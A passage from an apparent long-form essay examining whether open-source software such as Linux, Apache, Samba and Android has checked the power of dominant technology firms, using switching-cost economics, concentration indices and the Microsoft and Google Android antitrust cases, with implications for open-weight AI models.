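# Open-source software's record against platform and cloud concentration, and what it suggests about open-weight AI

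## The claim that open source checks dominant firms, and how to test it

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may use, change and share under its licence. It runs most of the world's servers and phones, and the largest commercial clouds depend on it. People disagree about whether it has limited the power of big technology companies. The disagreement now matters for AI too, because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These developers usually don't release the training data.

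The best-known case for optimism is "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", a letter that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published on 23 July 2024 together with new versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. The letter begins with the history of Unix, an operating system from around 1970. Large technology companies each invested in a closed version of Unix, but Linux, a free alternative, later displaced them. Zuckerberg attributes this to Linux's lower cost and developers' freedom to change its code, and expects AI to develop in a similar way. A notice on a Linux news site, LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), reproduced the political half of the argument, that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". The site's editors added that Llama's status as open source was "debatable at best". Meta later changed its policy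 on releasing models, but the argument does not depend on Meta.

Linux is now widely used on the dominant companies' clouds, which is awkward for the claim that open source checks dominant firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A cloud company needs a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many customers. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* recounts that Amazon began moving in 2017 to a hypervisor that builds on KVM, which an Amazon chief engineer described as Linux technology in remarks reported by TechTarget. Google also chose KVM. Honig and Porter (2017), in *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud*, described it as the foundation of the company's rented machines, and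 an undated Google Cloud white paper says Google's production servers run a stripped-down Linux. Microsoft has its own hypervisor, but Microsoft (2025) reported that 66% of its cloud customers' processor cores run Linux.

In his letter, Zuckerberg counts Linux's place in the cloud as part of its success. Someone worried about concentration could cite the same fact for the opposite conclusion. Neither conclusion follows from the fact alone, because nobody can observe how concentrated the cloud would be if it had been built on closed software. Testing the claim further requires looking at what open code does and for whom.

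### What an open licence permits

Programmers write source code, text that other programmers can read, and another program translates it into instructions for a machine. Buyers of a closed program usually receive only these instructions. They can run the program but can hardly study or alter it, and copyright bars them from passing on copies.

An open-source licence removes both obstacles. The standard list of conditions is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006). The source code must come in the form a programmer would prefer to work on, so deliberately scrambled code does not qualify. Anyone may sell the program or give it away without paying a royalty, and may modify it and distribute the result. The licence may not exclude any person, group or line of business. This last condition matters for concentration because it protects large companies as much as small ones,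 so a project cannot bar Amazon and keep its licence open.

Under the definition, a licence must *allow* people to distribute modified versions on the original terms but need not require them to, so it can be either permissive or copyleft. A permissive licence lets a company build a closed product on the code and keep its changes to itself. Copyleft licences forbid this by requiring anyone who redistributes the program, changed or not, to pass on the same rights. The GNU Project, which wrote the copyleft licence that Linux uses, explains in *What is Copyleft?* that the aim is to stop a "middleman" from taking free code, altering it and selling the result without the original freedoms. It says copyleft also encourages the release of improvements. An employer may want to make a programmer's improvements proprietary, but on learning that this would be illegal, the employer usually releases them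 rather than throwing them away.

Nyman and Lindman (2013), in *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, remind managers that ordinary copyleft requires them to share source code when they distribute a program, but not when they only modify it. A company can therefore change a copyleft program, run it on its own servers and sell only the results over a network without having to share the source. Cloud companies do much of their business this way. The GNU Project's stricter Affero GPL extends the duty to modified programs that serve the public online.

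Both kinds of licence grant the right to fork, which means to continue a project independently from a copy of its code. Much of the case for open source as a check on power rests on this right. Karl Fogel, in Producing OSS's *Social and Political Infrastructure*, compares project leaders to a ruler who must govern carefully because her subjects could copy her whole territory at any time and move to the copy. He holds that forks are very rare, since splitting a community usually hurts everyone in it, but that leaders compromise because a fork is possible.

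Nyman and Lindman go further, arguing that the right to fork makes vendor lock-in all but impossible. They have good examples. In 2010, long-standing contributors to OpenOffice, a free office suite, grew worried about how its owner was governing it, so they copied the code and founded LibreOffice, which later research found to be in good health. But they concede in the same article that a company that forks a successful product to win its customers still lacks the original's trademark, reputation, users and developers. I think this concession matters more than its place in the article suggests.

 

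In Fogel's analogy, subjects can copy the territory and live in the copy. This is nearly true for programmers. A business that uses the software can copy the code in a minute, but that doesn't move its data, its staff's habits or the machines it rents. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, a newsletter essay of October 2026, Kelkar interprets the whole record this way, arguing that the free-software movement set out to give freedom to computer users but freed developers instead.

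### What it costs to leave

In economics, a switching cost is everything a customer must spend or lose to move to another supplier. According to Klemperer (2005), *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, these costs arise whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. A customer is locked in when switching costs are so high that leaving is not worthwhile.

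Take a firm that pays its software supplier $100,000 a year. A rival offers something just as good for $70,000. Moving would cost $120,000 once: $70,000 to rewrite the firm's own programs so that they work with the new system, $30,000 to retrain staff, and $20,000 to transfer data and run both systems side by side for a while. If the firm plans three years ahead, it would save $90,000 and spend $120,000, so it stays. Over five years it would save $150,000, and leaving pays. Ignoring interest, the firm leaves when

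T × (p − q) > S

where T is the number of years it looks ahead, p the present supplier's yearly price, q the rival's price and S the switching cost. The present supplier can therefore charge up to q + S/T before losing the customer. With a three-year horizon that comes to $110,000, so the supplier in the example has room to raise its price by another $10,000.

Open code can lower both q and S. If the rival lowers q by giving the software away and charging $50,000 a year for support, the firm saves $150,000 over three years and switches. If both suppliers run the same open program, rewriting might cost $10,000 instead of $70,000. The switching cost, S, would then drop to $60,000, and the most the present supplier could charge would drop to $90,000. No licence reduces the other $50,000, which covers retraining and moving data.

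In that last case the supplier may well cut its price to $90,000 to keep the customer, who would then save $10,000 a year without switching. Anyone who counted only departures would conclude that open code had no effect. Fogel makes the same point about forks.

Suppliers know all this when they first compete for a customer. Klemperer calls the usual result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, with a low price to attract buyers and a high one once they are committed. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge and nobody is worse off. In most models, switching costs raise firms' profits, though Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets at the time. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, add that lock-in "is seldom absolute". They also distinguish switching costs from network effects, which arise when a user wants to be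 compatible with *other people*. A firm might easily afford to change its word processor but refuse because its clients all use the old one.

Klemperer argued from this theory that open source is at a disadvantage. The owner of a proprietary technology has an incentive to sell it cheaply early on, to win users whom others will follow. Nobody has that incentive when an "open" technology lacks a sponsor, and Klemperer gave Linux as an example. But Linux already had sponsors by then, some of them very large.

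### Why a company pays for software it gives away

Joel Spolsky, a programmer who ran a small software company, had explained those sponsors' motives in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). His explanation relies on complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people want hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when the price of its product's complements falls, and it gains most when they become commodities, interchangeable goods that competing sellers offer at little above cost. IBM was spending millions on open-source software in 2002. Spolsky argued that it did so because it was becoming a consulting business, and the less its clients paid for software, the more they could spend on consultants.

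Suppose every customer will pay at most $100 for a working system, which takes one machine and one copy of an operating system. A machine costs $30 to build, and an extra copy of the software costs nothing, which leaves $70 to divide. At first, one company sells the software for $40 and another sells the machines for $60. Then the software becomes free.

| Situation | Software price | Machine price | Software profit | Machine profit | Customer keeps |
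|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed software, one machine maker | $40 | $60 | $40 | $30 | $0 |
| Free software, one machine maker | $0 | $100 | $0 | $70 | $0 |
| Free software, a few machine makers | $0 | $65 | $0 | $35 | $35 |
| Free software, many machine makers | $0 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $70 |

Free software wipes out the software company's profit in every case. Whether customers gain depends on how many companies sell the machines. With a million customers, a lone machine maker earns an extra $40 million, so it could reasonably pay programmers up to that amount to make the software free. The example ignores that real customers differ in what they will pay. Cheaper software brings in new buyers, so even a lone machine maker would usually leave customers some of the gain, and competing machine makers would at least sell more machines.

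The strategy works only if the company still has something scarce to sell. Spolsky used Sun Microsystems as a warning. Sun made computers, but it funded free software and promoted Java, a system for running the same program on any machine. This was turning both software and hardware into commodities, and Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to profit from. The essay *Laws of Tech* states in general terms how the strategy succeeds. A company dominates one layer and encourages so much competition in the adjacent layers that no rival monopolist can arise there.

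The layer that stays scarce can change. In 2002 Spolsky thought it was easy for software to commoditise hardware but "incredibly hard" for hardware to commoditise software, since a disk from an IBM computer would work in a Dell, while people found it a nuisance to switch even to a free office suite. Matt Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* (2021) describes the reverse, in which the owners of hardware commoditise software. Zuckerberg's letter fits the pattern as well. He says openly that selling access to AI models is not Meta's business, so Meta could make models cheap for everyone without losing much revenue. A sponsor's self-interest is a reason to ask which layer it hopes to keep, though the argument may still be right.

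### Measuring concentration, and what to ask besides

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. For a market of n firms with percentage shares s₁ to sₙ,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose squared shares add up to 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many small firms scores close to zero. American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is a little under four in the example.

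The index depends on where one draws the market's edges. If a hundred equal companies distribute a free operating system and one company makes all the machines it runs on, the HHI is 100 for the software and 10,000 for the machines. An advocate of open source and a critic could each quote a correct figure. Nor does the index reveal whether customers could leave if they wanted to. Four further questions help to fill in what it omits:

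1. Can users obtain a working substitute without the dominant firm's permission? The word "working" is there because a legal copy of the code may be useless without data, services or hardware that the firm controls.
2. Do they leave in practice? Departures are the plainest evidence, but a supplier that cuts prices or drops a hated condition to prevent them has also felt the pressure.
3. Do new suppliers enter? Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to spare small entrants who serve new customers and to stop large ones who must win over other firms' customers, so the size of the entrants matters as well as their number.
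4. Who decides the technology's direction? Everyone may hold the code while one company employs most of the people who understand it. Spolsky warned that programmers' time is scarce even when the software is free, and a fork has to find some.

The answers can differ within a single case. A program may be easy to copy and attract dozens of new sellers while one company still decides what goes into the next version.

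"Power" also has several meanings in this debate, and Zuckerberg's sentence does not specify one. Market power is the ability to charge more or offer less than competition would allow without losing customers. Control of access is the ability to decide who may use something and on what conditions. It belongs to whoever owns a control point, a part of a system that others must use, and it can exist even when the product is free. For example, a company can give away a phone's operating system and still decide which apps reach its users. Political or coercive power is the ability to bend governments, or to make people comply through law, surveillance or force.

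Evidence about one of these does not necessarily settle another. A market of ten equal companies renting out computers would have an HHI of 1,000, and the companies might charge barely more than cost. A government could still order all ten to cut off the same customer. Open weights can even have opposite effects at the same time. A model that lets a small company undercut a large one also lets a police force run its own surveillance system, with no supplier able to refuse.

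## Linux and Apache against closed Unix and Windows

Advocates of open source cite Linux and Apache more than any other projects. Both succeeded on servers, the machines that send web pages and files to other computers. In the same years, Linux did little to reduce Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers, although it was just as free there.

### How Linux displaced closed Unix

Unix was developed at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. AT&T had little idea what to do with it and, as Kelkar recounts, licensed it to universities for $150 to $800 with no royalties. Computer scientists adapted it for their laboratories and taught students with it. By the 1990s, businesses mostly bought closed versions that each ran on one maker's machines, such as Sun's Solaris, IBM's AIX and Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, peteridah, a former Sun administrator, remembers customers buying specialised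 hardware, vendor support and certified engineers as a bundle, and says no responsible bank would have trusted its main systems to software written by hobbyists.

The GNU Project began writing a free replacement for Unix in 1983. It finished many tools but not the kernel, the core program that shares out a machine's processor and memory. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released one in 1991. The combined system behaved much like Unix and ran on ordinary PCs with Intel processors.

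Linux saved Unix customers a lot of money and was easy for them to switch to. An Intel machine with a free operating system cost far less than a Sun. Programs written for Unix needed little rewriting, and administrators already knew the commands. A firm that moved from Unix to Windows could also buy cheaper machines, but it had to rewrite its programs and retrain its administrators. In August 1998, Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft engineer, wrote a confidential memo that was later published as *Halloween Document I (Version 1.17)* (1998). He told colleagues that Linux's Unix heritage gave some organisations a lower switching cost than Windows NT, Microsoft's server system. He added that no other version of Unix had gained server share in recent years.

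The research firm IDC put Linux at about 25% of new server operating systems shipped in 1999, up from about 16% in 1998, while Windows NT stayed at 38%. Such counts are rough, because people can install one free copy on any number of machines. peteridah recalls that by the early 2000s, Intel machines running Linux were taking real work from Sun. Spolsky had asked what Sun would have left to sell. Sun eventually adopted Linux too, and in 2009 Oracle agreed to buy the company for roughly $7.4 billion.

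Linux was only partly responsible for the decline of closed Unix. Intel machines were undercutting Sun's on price whichever operating system they ran, and they could run Windows NT as well as Linux.

### How Apache won the web server market, and what followed

A web server is a program that sends pages to a visitor's browser. The server and browser communicate through HTTP, a protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages. HTTP is public, and in the 1990s it was simple.

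In early 1995 the most popular web server was a public-domain program from the University of Illinois. Work on it had stalled the year before, and people who ran websites were writing their own fixes and extensions. Eight of them formed a group to pool these changes and released Apache that April. Less than a year after the group formed, Apache was the most widely used server on the internet. It was in effect a fork, but it avoided the usual handicaps of forks because the original had lost its developers and the people who started Apache were themselves users who needed it to work.

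Netscape, then the leading browser company, sold its own web servers, and Microsoft supplied one, IIS, with Windows NT. Neither caught up with Apache in those years. In autumn 1998 Eric Raymond, the open-source advocate who published and annotated the Microsoft memo, put Apache's share at 54% and rising and IIS's at around 14% and falling. Raymond was partisan, but Valloppillil also ranked Apache "far and away" first. Apache led even though, by Valloppillil's account, IIS soundly beat it on a standard performance test.

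Apache has since lost its lead to nginx, another open-source web server, and to Cloudflare, a company that handles websites' traffic on its own network. In Netcraft's *February 2021 Web Server Survey* (2021), Apache still served 25.6% of the million busiest sites, 2.4 percentage points more than nginx. By Netcraft's *March 2023 Web Server Survey* (2023), nginx had passed Apache by 21.37% to 21.18%, and Cloudflare was already ahead of both. In Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026), Cloudflare had 28.3%, nginx 20.0% and Apache 15.6%.

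The ranking changes when machines are counted instead of sites. In July 2026, nginx ran on 43.9% of web-facing computers, Apache on 18.8% and Microsoft's software on 5.7%. W3Techs (2026), using another method, found Microsoft's IIS on 3.1% of websites that month and Apache on 23.1%. By both measures, Microsoft's challenge to open web servers failed. Linux has done at least as well as those servers, even on Microsoft's cloud.

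These shares also show that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can be badly misleading where code is open. In 1998 Apache and IIS alone brought the index for web servers above 3,100, far over the threshold for a highly concentrated market. In July 2026 the four leading programs across all sites had shares of 20.4%, 16.7%, 11.5% and 8.0%, which puts the index between 890 and 1,240. From these figures alone, a competition lawyer would conclude that power in this market had dispersed.

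But the leader among the busiest sites today, Cloudflare, is one company's service, whereas anyone could copy Apache, the leader in 1998, and nobody could raise its price. Netcraft reported in 2021 that Cloudflare had first based its servers on nginx, then moved towards in-house software. A website's owner can still leave Cloudflare and download nginx, but nginx doesn't come with a worldwide network like the one Cloudflare sells access to.

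### Why servers suited open code

Valloppillil listed several reasons why servers were more exposed to open source than desktops. A server performs a few well-defined jobs, such as relaying mail or storing files, and the professionals who run it can tolerate awkward software. Replacing one is also a small commitment, because office workers don't notice when their mail passes through a different machine. He wrote that Linux often ran on "old 486's in back closets", PCs too dated for anything else. An administrator could install it there without asking a manager to approve a purchase.

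Public protocols mattered most because they let browsers fetch pages from Apache and IIS in the same way. A site's owner could switch servers without visitors having to change anything, so network effects did not tie the site to its server software.

Open-source servers also had the sponsors that Klemperer thought open technologies would lack, and each sponsor had something else to sell. Small internet providers with little cash employed the first Apache developers. Cobalt, a start-up that made simple servers, paid programmers to work on Linux because it aimed to sell a complete machine for about $1,000, when Windows NT Server alone listed at $800. Red Hat and Caldera sold packaged versions of Linux with support, and each employed full-time developers whose work the other could use. Valloppillil described the two companies as "implicitly colluding" to enlarge the Linux market instead of fighting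 over it.

IBM adopted Apache in 1998 and assigned developers to it. Valloppillil thought IBM wanted the web server to become a commodity so that profits would come from the more specialised business software it sold on top. Customers also gained, because competition among the many makers of Intel machines prevented any of them from keeping for itself what buyers saved on software.

IBM's money did not give it control of Apache. A change to the code needed three votes in favour and no veto, and existing members of the core group nominated new ones. Netscape, by contrast, kept the final decision on changes for itself when it released its browser's code as Mozilla in April 1998. Valloppillil thought this would put volunteers off, and found that messages on three Mozilla mailing lists had fallen by between 58% and 73% by June. He called that evidence extremely unscientific, and fading excitement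 after the launch could also explain the drop.

### Microsoft's plan for the protocols

Raymond received the memo in late October 1998 and published it at the end of the month, hence the name "Halloween". Chalmers reported at the time that Microsoft's public-relations firm had confirmed Valloppillil wrote it. Microsoft dismissed it as an engineering study that did not set policy. A companion memo dealt with Linux alone.

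Valloppillil judged open source "a direct, short-term revenue and platform threat", especially on servers. He also saw that Microsoft's usual methods, undercutting a rival or buying it, would not work against Linux, because it had no owner and its users could keep developing it if any one sponsor failed. Microsoft therefore had to "target a process rather than a company".

He mainly proposed attacking what the process depended on. Linux could win, he wrote, "as long as services / protocols are commodities", which Salon (1998) explained as building blocks that no single company controlled. By extending the simple public protocols and inventing new ones, Microsoft could "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry into the market".

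The plan was roughly that Microsoft would add a useful function to a public protocol, and the function would work fully only between Windows PCs and Windows servers. Once offices relied on it, a Linux server could no longer do everything they needed, even though Linux would still be free to copy. Linux programmers would have to guess how the function worked, and by the time they guessed correctly, Microsoft could have added another.

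Tech Monitor reported that Edmund Muth, a Microsoft product manager, answered the outcry by arguing that proprietary versions of internet standards would benefit customers through better integration. He thought customers cared less about whether different makers' systems worked together. His argument had some merit, because a company that controls both ends of a connection can add features faster than a standards committee. Plenty of customers bought Windows servers because they worked so well with Windows PCs, though those customers would find it harder to leave later.

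Valloppillil complained that Apache's share of the web server market "slows our ability to extend the protocol to support new applications". An addition to HTTP was of little use if more than half of all websites ran a server that didn't support it. Apache's popularity therefore helped preserve the public protocol that had let it enter the market.

### Why the desktop stayed with Windows

The American government sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly. In its findings of fact of 5 November 1999, the trial court in *United States v. Microsoft* said that Windows had held more than 90% of the market for Intel-compatible PC operating systems in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95% in the last two.

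The court called the reason for this the applications barrier to entry. People choose an operating system for the programs it runs. Writing a program costs a great deal and copying it costs almost nothing, so developers write first for the system with the most users, and many never pay to convert their programs for another. That attracts more users to the leading system, and more developers follow them. A new system struggles to attract users without applications, and no developer wants to be the first to write for it before it has users.

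Windows had over 70,000 applications, and money alone was not enough for a rival to close the gap. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers for its OS/2 system, which at its peak had about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market. IBM gave up the effort in 1996. Apple had more than 12,000 applications, but the court held that it still could not constrain Microsoft's prices.

Linux had between ten and fifteen million users by then, most of them running servers. The court saw no sign that open-source development would free Linux from the same circle. It conceded that volunteers, who don't need sales, have no financial reason to prefer Windows and might prefer Linux on principle. They might produce a good browser and an office suite, but the court doubted there were enough of them to write and maintain the whole range of programs that ordinary users want. PC makers agreed,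 and none planned to replace Windows with Linux on any appreciable number of desktop machines.

Buyers also had little to gain from a free desktop system. Microsoft's internal study had found that $89 was the price that would bring in the most revenue for a Windows 98 upgrade, and the court saw no reason to think that $49 would have been unprofitable. A buyer who chose Linux could save at most the price of Windows, a small part of the cost of a PC, and would have to replace every application. By contrast, Cobalt could nearly halve the price of a server, and the buyer needed only a handful of programs. Linux was free under the same licence in both markets, but the results were opposite because switching costs were so different.

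Copying the interfaces through which applications use Windows might have avoided the barrier by letting Windows programs run on Linux. The court considered this virtually impossible because there were thousands of interfaces and Microsoft kept adding more. The Wine project was already attempting it, and Valloppillil noted that Wine could run some older versions of Microsoft Office.

The court expected that if anything weakened Windows, it would be a shift to running programs on distant servers through a browser. Much everyday software later moved to the web, and much of it ran on open-source servers. This move has affected desktop users' choices more than desktop Linux has.

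### Samba and the office server

The work group server, as European officials called it, was a third kind of machine, between the public web server and the desktop PC. It stores an office's shared files, manages the printers and checks who may log in. Like a web server, it is run by professionals, but it has to work closely with Windows PCs through protocols that Microsoft designed.

Samba is an open-source program that lets a Linux or Unix machine do this job. Its programmers, led at first by its Australian creator Andrew Tridgell, had little documentation, so they had to work out Microsoft's protocols themselves. The industry had earlier been able to get such specifications indirectly, through a licence Microsoft gave AT&T. In September 1998 Sun asked Microsoft for documentation of Active Directory, Microsoft's new system for organising office networks. Microsoft refused, and in December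 Sun complained to the European Commission, the European Union's competition authority.

Microsoft argued in its defence that Samba's existence proved competitors could do without documentation, as Tridgell recounts in *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007). At a hearing in November 2003, Jeremy Allison, another Samba developer, replied by describing how the lack of documentation held the project back. A dominant firm can make the same argument about almost any open-source rival, and regulators then have to ask whether the rival works as a substitute.

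The European Commission ruled against Microsoft on 24 March 2004. The published summary, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (European Commission, 2007), has the wrong month in its title. It put Microsoft's share of the work group server market above 50% on every measure and between 60% and 75% on most. Customers valued security and reliability, but they valued compatibility with Windows more. In the full decision, the European Commission (2004) observed that Unix and Linux had succeeded on large servers and at the edge of networks, where web servers sit, but not in work groups. Most of the work needed to compete in work groups was making the system communicate with Windows PCs and manage them.

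The Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the specifications of its protocols, though not its source code, within 120 days, but Samba waited three years and nine months for them. While appealing the decision, Microsoft settled with Sun, Novell and other companies for a total of about $3.6 billion. Sun and Novell, which had supplied much of the technical evidence, then took no further part in the case. Free Software Foundation Europe, a non-profit, stayed in it with technical help from Samba's developers. The Court of First Instance (2007) upheld the essentials of the decision on 17 September. The Commission also fined Microsoft €497 million for the abuse. Linux Pro Magazine's *Commission Fines Microsoft 899 m Euros* reported a later fine of €899 million for failing to comply.

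On 20 December 2007 a non-profit foundation created for the purpose signed an agreement with Microsoft. The Samba Team (2007) credited the agreement to the 2004 decision and the failed appeal. *The PFIF Agreement* (Tridgell, 2007) sets out the terms. The foundation made a one-time payment of €10,000 to Microsoft, and Tridgell found it odd that Microsoft should be paid as part of its penalty. Developers who joined could read the protocol documentation if they kept it confidential, and could publish the code they wrote from it under Samba's usual copyleft licence. Microsoft also listed the patents it might enforce and promised not to use others against anyone who made or distributed software for these protocols.

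Nine years had passed since Sun's request. Throughout that time, Samba's licence had let anyone use and improve the program, but a competition authority had to compel Microsoft to explain its protocols because the licence could not.

### What the savings are worth

Official statistics record software at the price people pay, so Apache, which is free, adds nothing to them. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2014), Greenstein and Nagle took a 1% sample of outward-facing web servers in the United States and priced the copies of Apache as if their owners had bought comparable commercial software. Their estimate was $2 billion to $12 billion, equal to 1.3% to 8.7% of the country's recorded stock of packaged software.

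Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, covered many more programs, with data on their use at millions of firms worldwide. They estimated that recreating the most widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every firm that used a program had to write its own replacement. Firms would then have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

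The second estimate is about 2,100 times the first because it counts the same work again for each firm. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and 2,000 firms use it. The first method counts $100,000, and the second counts $200 million, as if each firm had written the program itself. But if the free program had never existed, some company would probably have written it and sold copies. At $5,000 a copy, the firms would have paid $10 million in total. The $8.8 trillion is therefore the value of open source compared with a world in which nobody sells a substitute, and it is far too high as an estimate of what users would have paid.

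Neither study was designed to measure concentration, and a large saving doesn't show that control is widely spread. In Greenstein and Nagle's method, a million Apache servers priced at $1,000 each are worth $1 billion whether a million firms run one each or one firm runs them all. Hoffmann and colleagues do count separate firms, but a firm that saves on its web server may still rent its machines and database from a single supplier, and may even spend the saving there. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that this happened on a large scale, because free web servers helped make the commercial internet possible and its growth created demand for proprietary databases and cloud computing.

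Hoffmann and colleagues also found that 5% of open-source developers created 96% of the value to users. So although anyone may change the code, far fewer people have the knowledge needed to direct its development.

### Server computing without Linux

Comparing web servers with work group servers is the best available way to judge whether fewer companies would have controlled server computing without Linux. Microsoft sold to both markets, and Linux was available in both. Microsoft had around 14% of the web server market in 1998, but its share reached 60% to 75% in work group servers, where customers depended on its protocols. Its strength on the desktop was clearly enough to win it a server market when rivals could not connect properly.

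Yet because Linux was present in both markets, the comparison is better evidence for public protocols than for open code. Valloppillil's complaint about Apache is more direct evidence about open code. He told colleagues that Apache's share was hampering Microsoft's attempts to extend HTTP, and he had no reason to flatter a competitor. Without Apache or something like it, Microsoft would have had a better chance of doing to the web what it did to office networks. It is hard to judge how much better, since Netscape and the Unix companies would have resisted too.

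The main difficulty in judging Linux's effect is that something like it already existed. FreeBSD, a free system descended from the University of California's version of Unix, was available by 1993 and ran on the same Intel machines. If Torvalds had never written Linux, many of its users and sponsors might have gathered around FreeBSD, and the market today might look much the same. Without any open-source Unix, however, Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard would have kept some customers on expensive hardware. The main choices on cheap Intel machines would have been Windows NT and closed versions of Unix from smaller companies such as SCO, which Valloppillil already thought in danger from Linux. Microsoft would probably have taken a larger part of that market and charged more for it. On the desktop, where Microsoft faced no serious rival, the court found that it set the price of Windows 98 without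 considering what competitors charged.

That judgement covers only operating systems and web servers. peteridah argues that the largest fortunes from Linux went to companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to rent an operating system on someone else's terms, and that these companies gained more power over infrastructure than Sun or IBM ever had. Licence fees on every machine might have slowed their growth, but might also have slowed that of smaller competitors, which had less money to pay them. No comparable industry grew up without free software, so it is unclear which effect would have been stronger.

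## Android and Chromium under Google's control

Linux made little headway on desktop PCs, but it reached billions of people through their phones. Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, runs on the Linux kernel, and Google publishes Android's source code. By July 2018, about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide ran Android, according to the European Commission. Many competing manufacturers sold these devices, and hardly any of them developed a version of Android independent of Google, though they could legally have copied the code to do so.

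In 2005 Google bought the company that had started Android, because it expected people to begin searching the web from phones. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it benefits when cheap phones bring more people online. It also feared that the owners of closed phone systems would block its search engine. Giving away an operating system helped make phones cheaper and protected Google from being shut out, provided that the phones sent their users to Google.

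### What Google publishes and what it keeps

The Android Open Source Project is the part of Android whose source code Google publishes. It covers the basic features of a phone's operating system, such as drawing the screen, running apps and making calls. Most of the code carries a permissive licence, so manufacturers can keep their changes private.

Much of what a buyer recognises as Android is closed-source. Google owns the Play Store, the main source of Android apps outside China, as well as Google Search, Chrome, Maps and YouTube. It also owns Play Services, a program that runs in the background and supports other companies' apps. A taxi app, for example, often relies on Play Services to show a map or notify a passenger that the driver has arrived. The app uses Play Services through an API, a set of commands that one program offers to others.

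On a phone with only the open code, those commands don't work. The taxi app may open but show an empty map. The phone's seller has to write substitutes for Google's services and then persuade the developers of thousands of apps to adapt to them. Google did not dispute that the gap between its closed APIs and the published code grew throughout the period covered by the European case against it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026). That period began in 2011, so a company that forked Android in 2018 had more to replace than one that forked it in 2011.

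### Three contracts

Manufacturers that want Google's apps have to sign contracts with Google. The European case concerned three kinds.

Google licensed the Play Store to manufacturers under distribution agreements that required them to pre-install Google Search and, from August 2012, Chrome. Phone owners could still download a rival search app or browser, but many people keep using whatever is already on the phone.

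Under a revenue share agreement, Google paid manufacturers and mobile networks part of its advertising revenue if they promised not to pre-install a competing search service on any device in an agreed range. A rival that wanted to be pre-installed on one model therefore had to compensate the manufacturer for losing Google's payments on the whole range.

Google licensed the Play Store only to manufacturers that had signed an anti-fragmentation agreement. The agreement required every device they sold with Android or an Android fork to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass its tests, including devices with no Google apps.

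Suppose a manufacturer earns $20 on each of the 20 million phones it sells a year, and nearly all the buyers expect the Play Store. It wants to try an incompatible fork on 500,000 phones, on which it hopes to earn $40 each. The trial would bring in $20 million, but it would breach Google's anti-fragmentation agreement and put at risk the licence on which the other $400 million depends. No sensible manager would approve it, however good the fork was. The agreements kept every large phone maker that sold Google's apps from starting with a small trial, as an administrator could in the 1990s by testing Linux on an old PC without telling anyone.

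### The European case

FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission in March 2013. On 18 July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had used all these restrictions to protect its dominance in search, and fined it €4.34 billion.

Google appealed to the General Court, which had ruled against Microsoft in 2007 under an earlier name. On 14 September 2022 the court upheld most of the decision but threw out the finding on revenue sharing, because the Commission had overstated how much of the market those agreements covered and made four errors in testing whether an equally efficient search company could have matched Google's payments. The court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026). The fine is final because no higher court can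 hear the case.

Google's best argument was that compatibility rules make Android useful. If every manufacturer altered the system in its own way, developers would have to test each app on dozens of versions, and small developers would support only the most popular versions. Buyers would then avoid the less popular phones, which could leave fewer competing manufacturers. The Commission acknowledged in court that Android had increased opportunities for Google's competitors.

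The court did not decide whether fragmentation is harmful. It pointed out that the Commission had never objected to compatibility rules for phones with Google's apps, only to Google's ban on the same manufacturers selling incompatible phones without them. Those phones would not break anything on a phone that had Google's apps. Google also said it had to protect its reputation. The court replied that Google could have used trademark law to keep the names "Google" and "Android" off incompatible devices. When Google complained that fork makers would profit from its technology for free, the court answered that this followed from Google's choice to publish the code.

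Google also argued that its pre-installation conditions for Search and Chrome paid for a free operating system, but the court held that Google had not proved it needed them to recover its costs. Google's internal documents were more damaging, because they indicated that the anti-fragmentation terms were meant partly to deny developers of incompatible forks a commercial market.

In their law firm commentary *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make abuse easier to prove in later cases. One reason is that the judges did not require the Commission to work out what would have happened without the agreements. That may be sound law, since nobody can observe such a market, but it means the judgment doesn't establish that any fork would have succeeded.

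### Amazon had the code without the services

Amazon made the most serious attempt by a Western company to sell devices running an incompatible fork of Android. It used its fork, Fire OS, first on tablets and then on the Fire phone, released in the United States in July 2014. The phone had no Play Store, Google Maps or YouTube app. Amazon's store offered about 240,000 apps, while Google's had more than a million.

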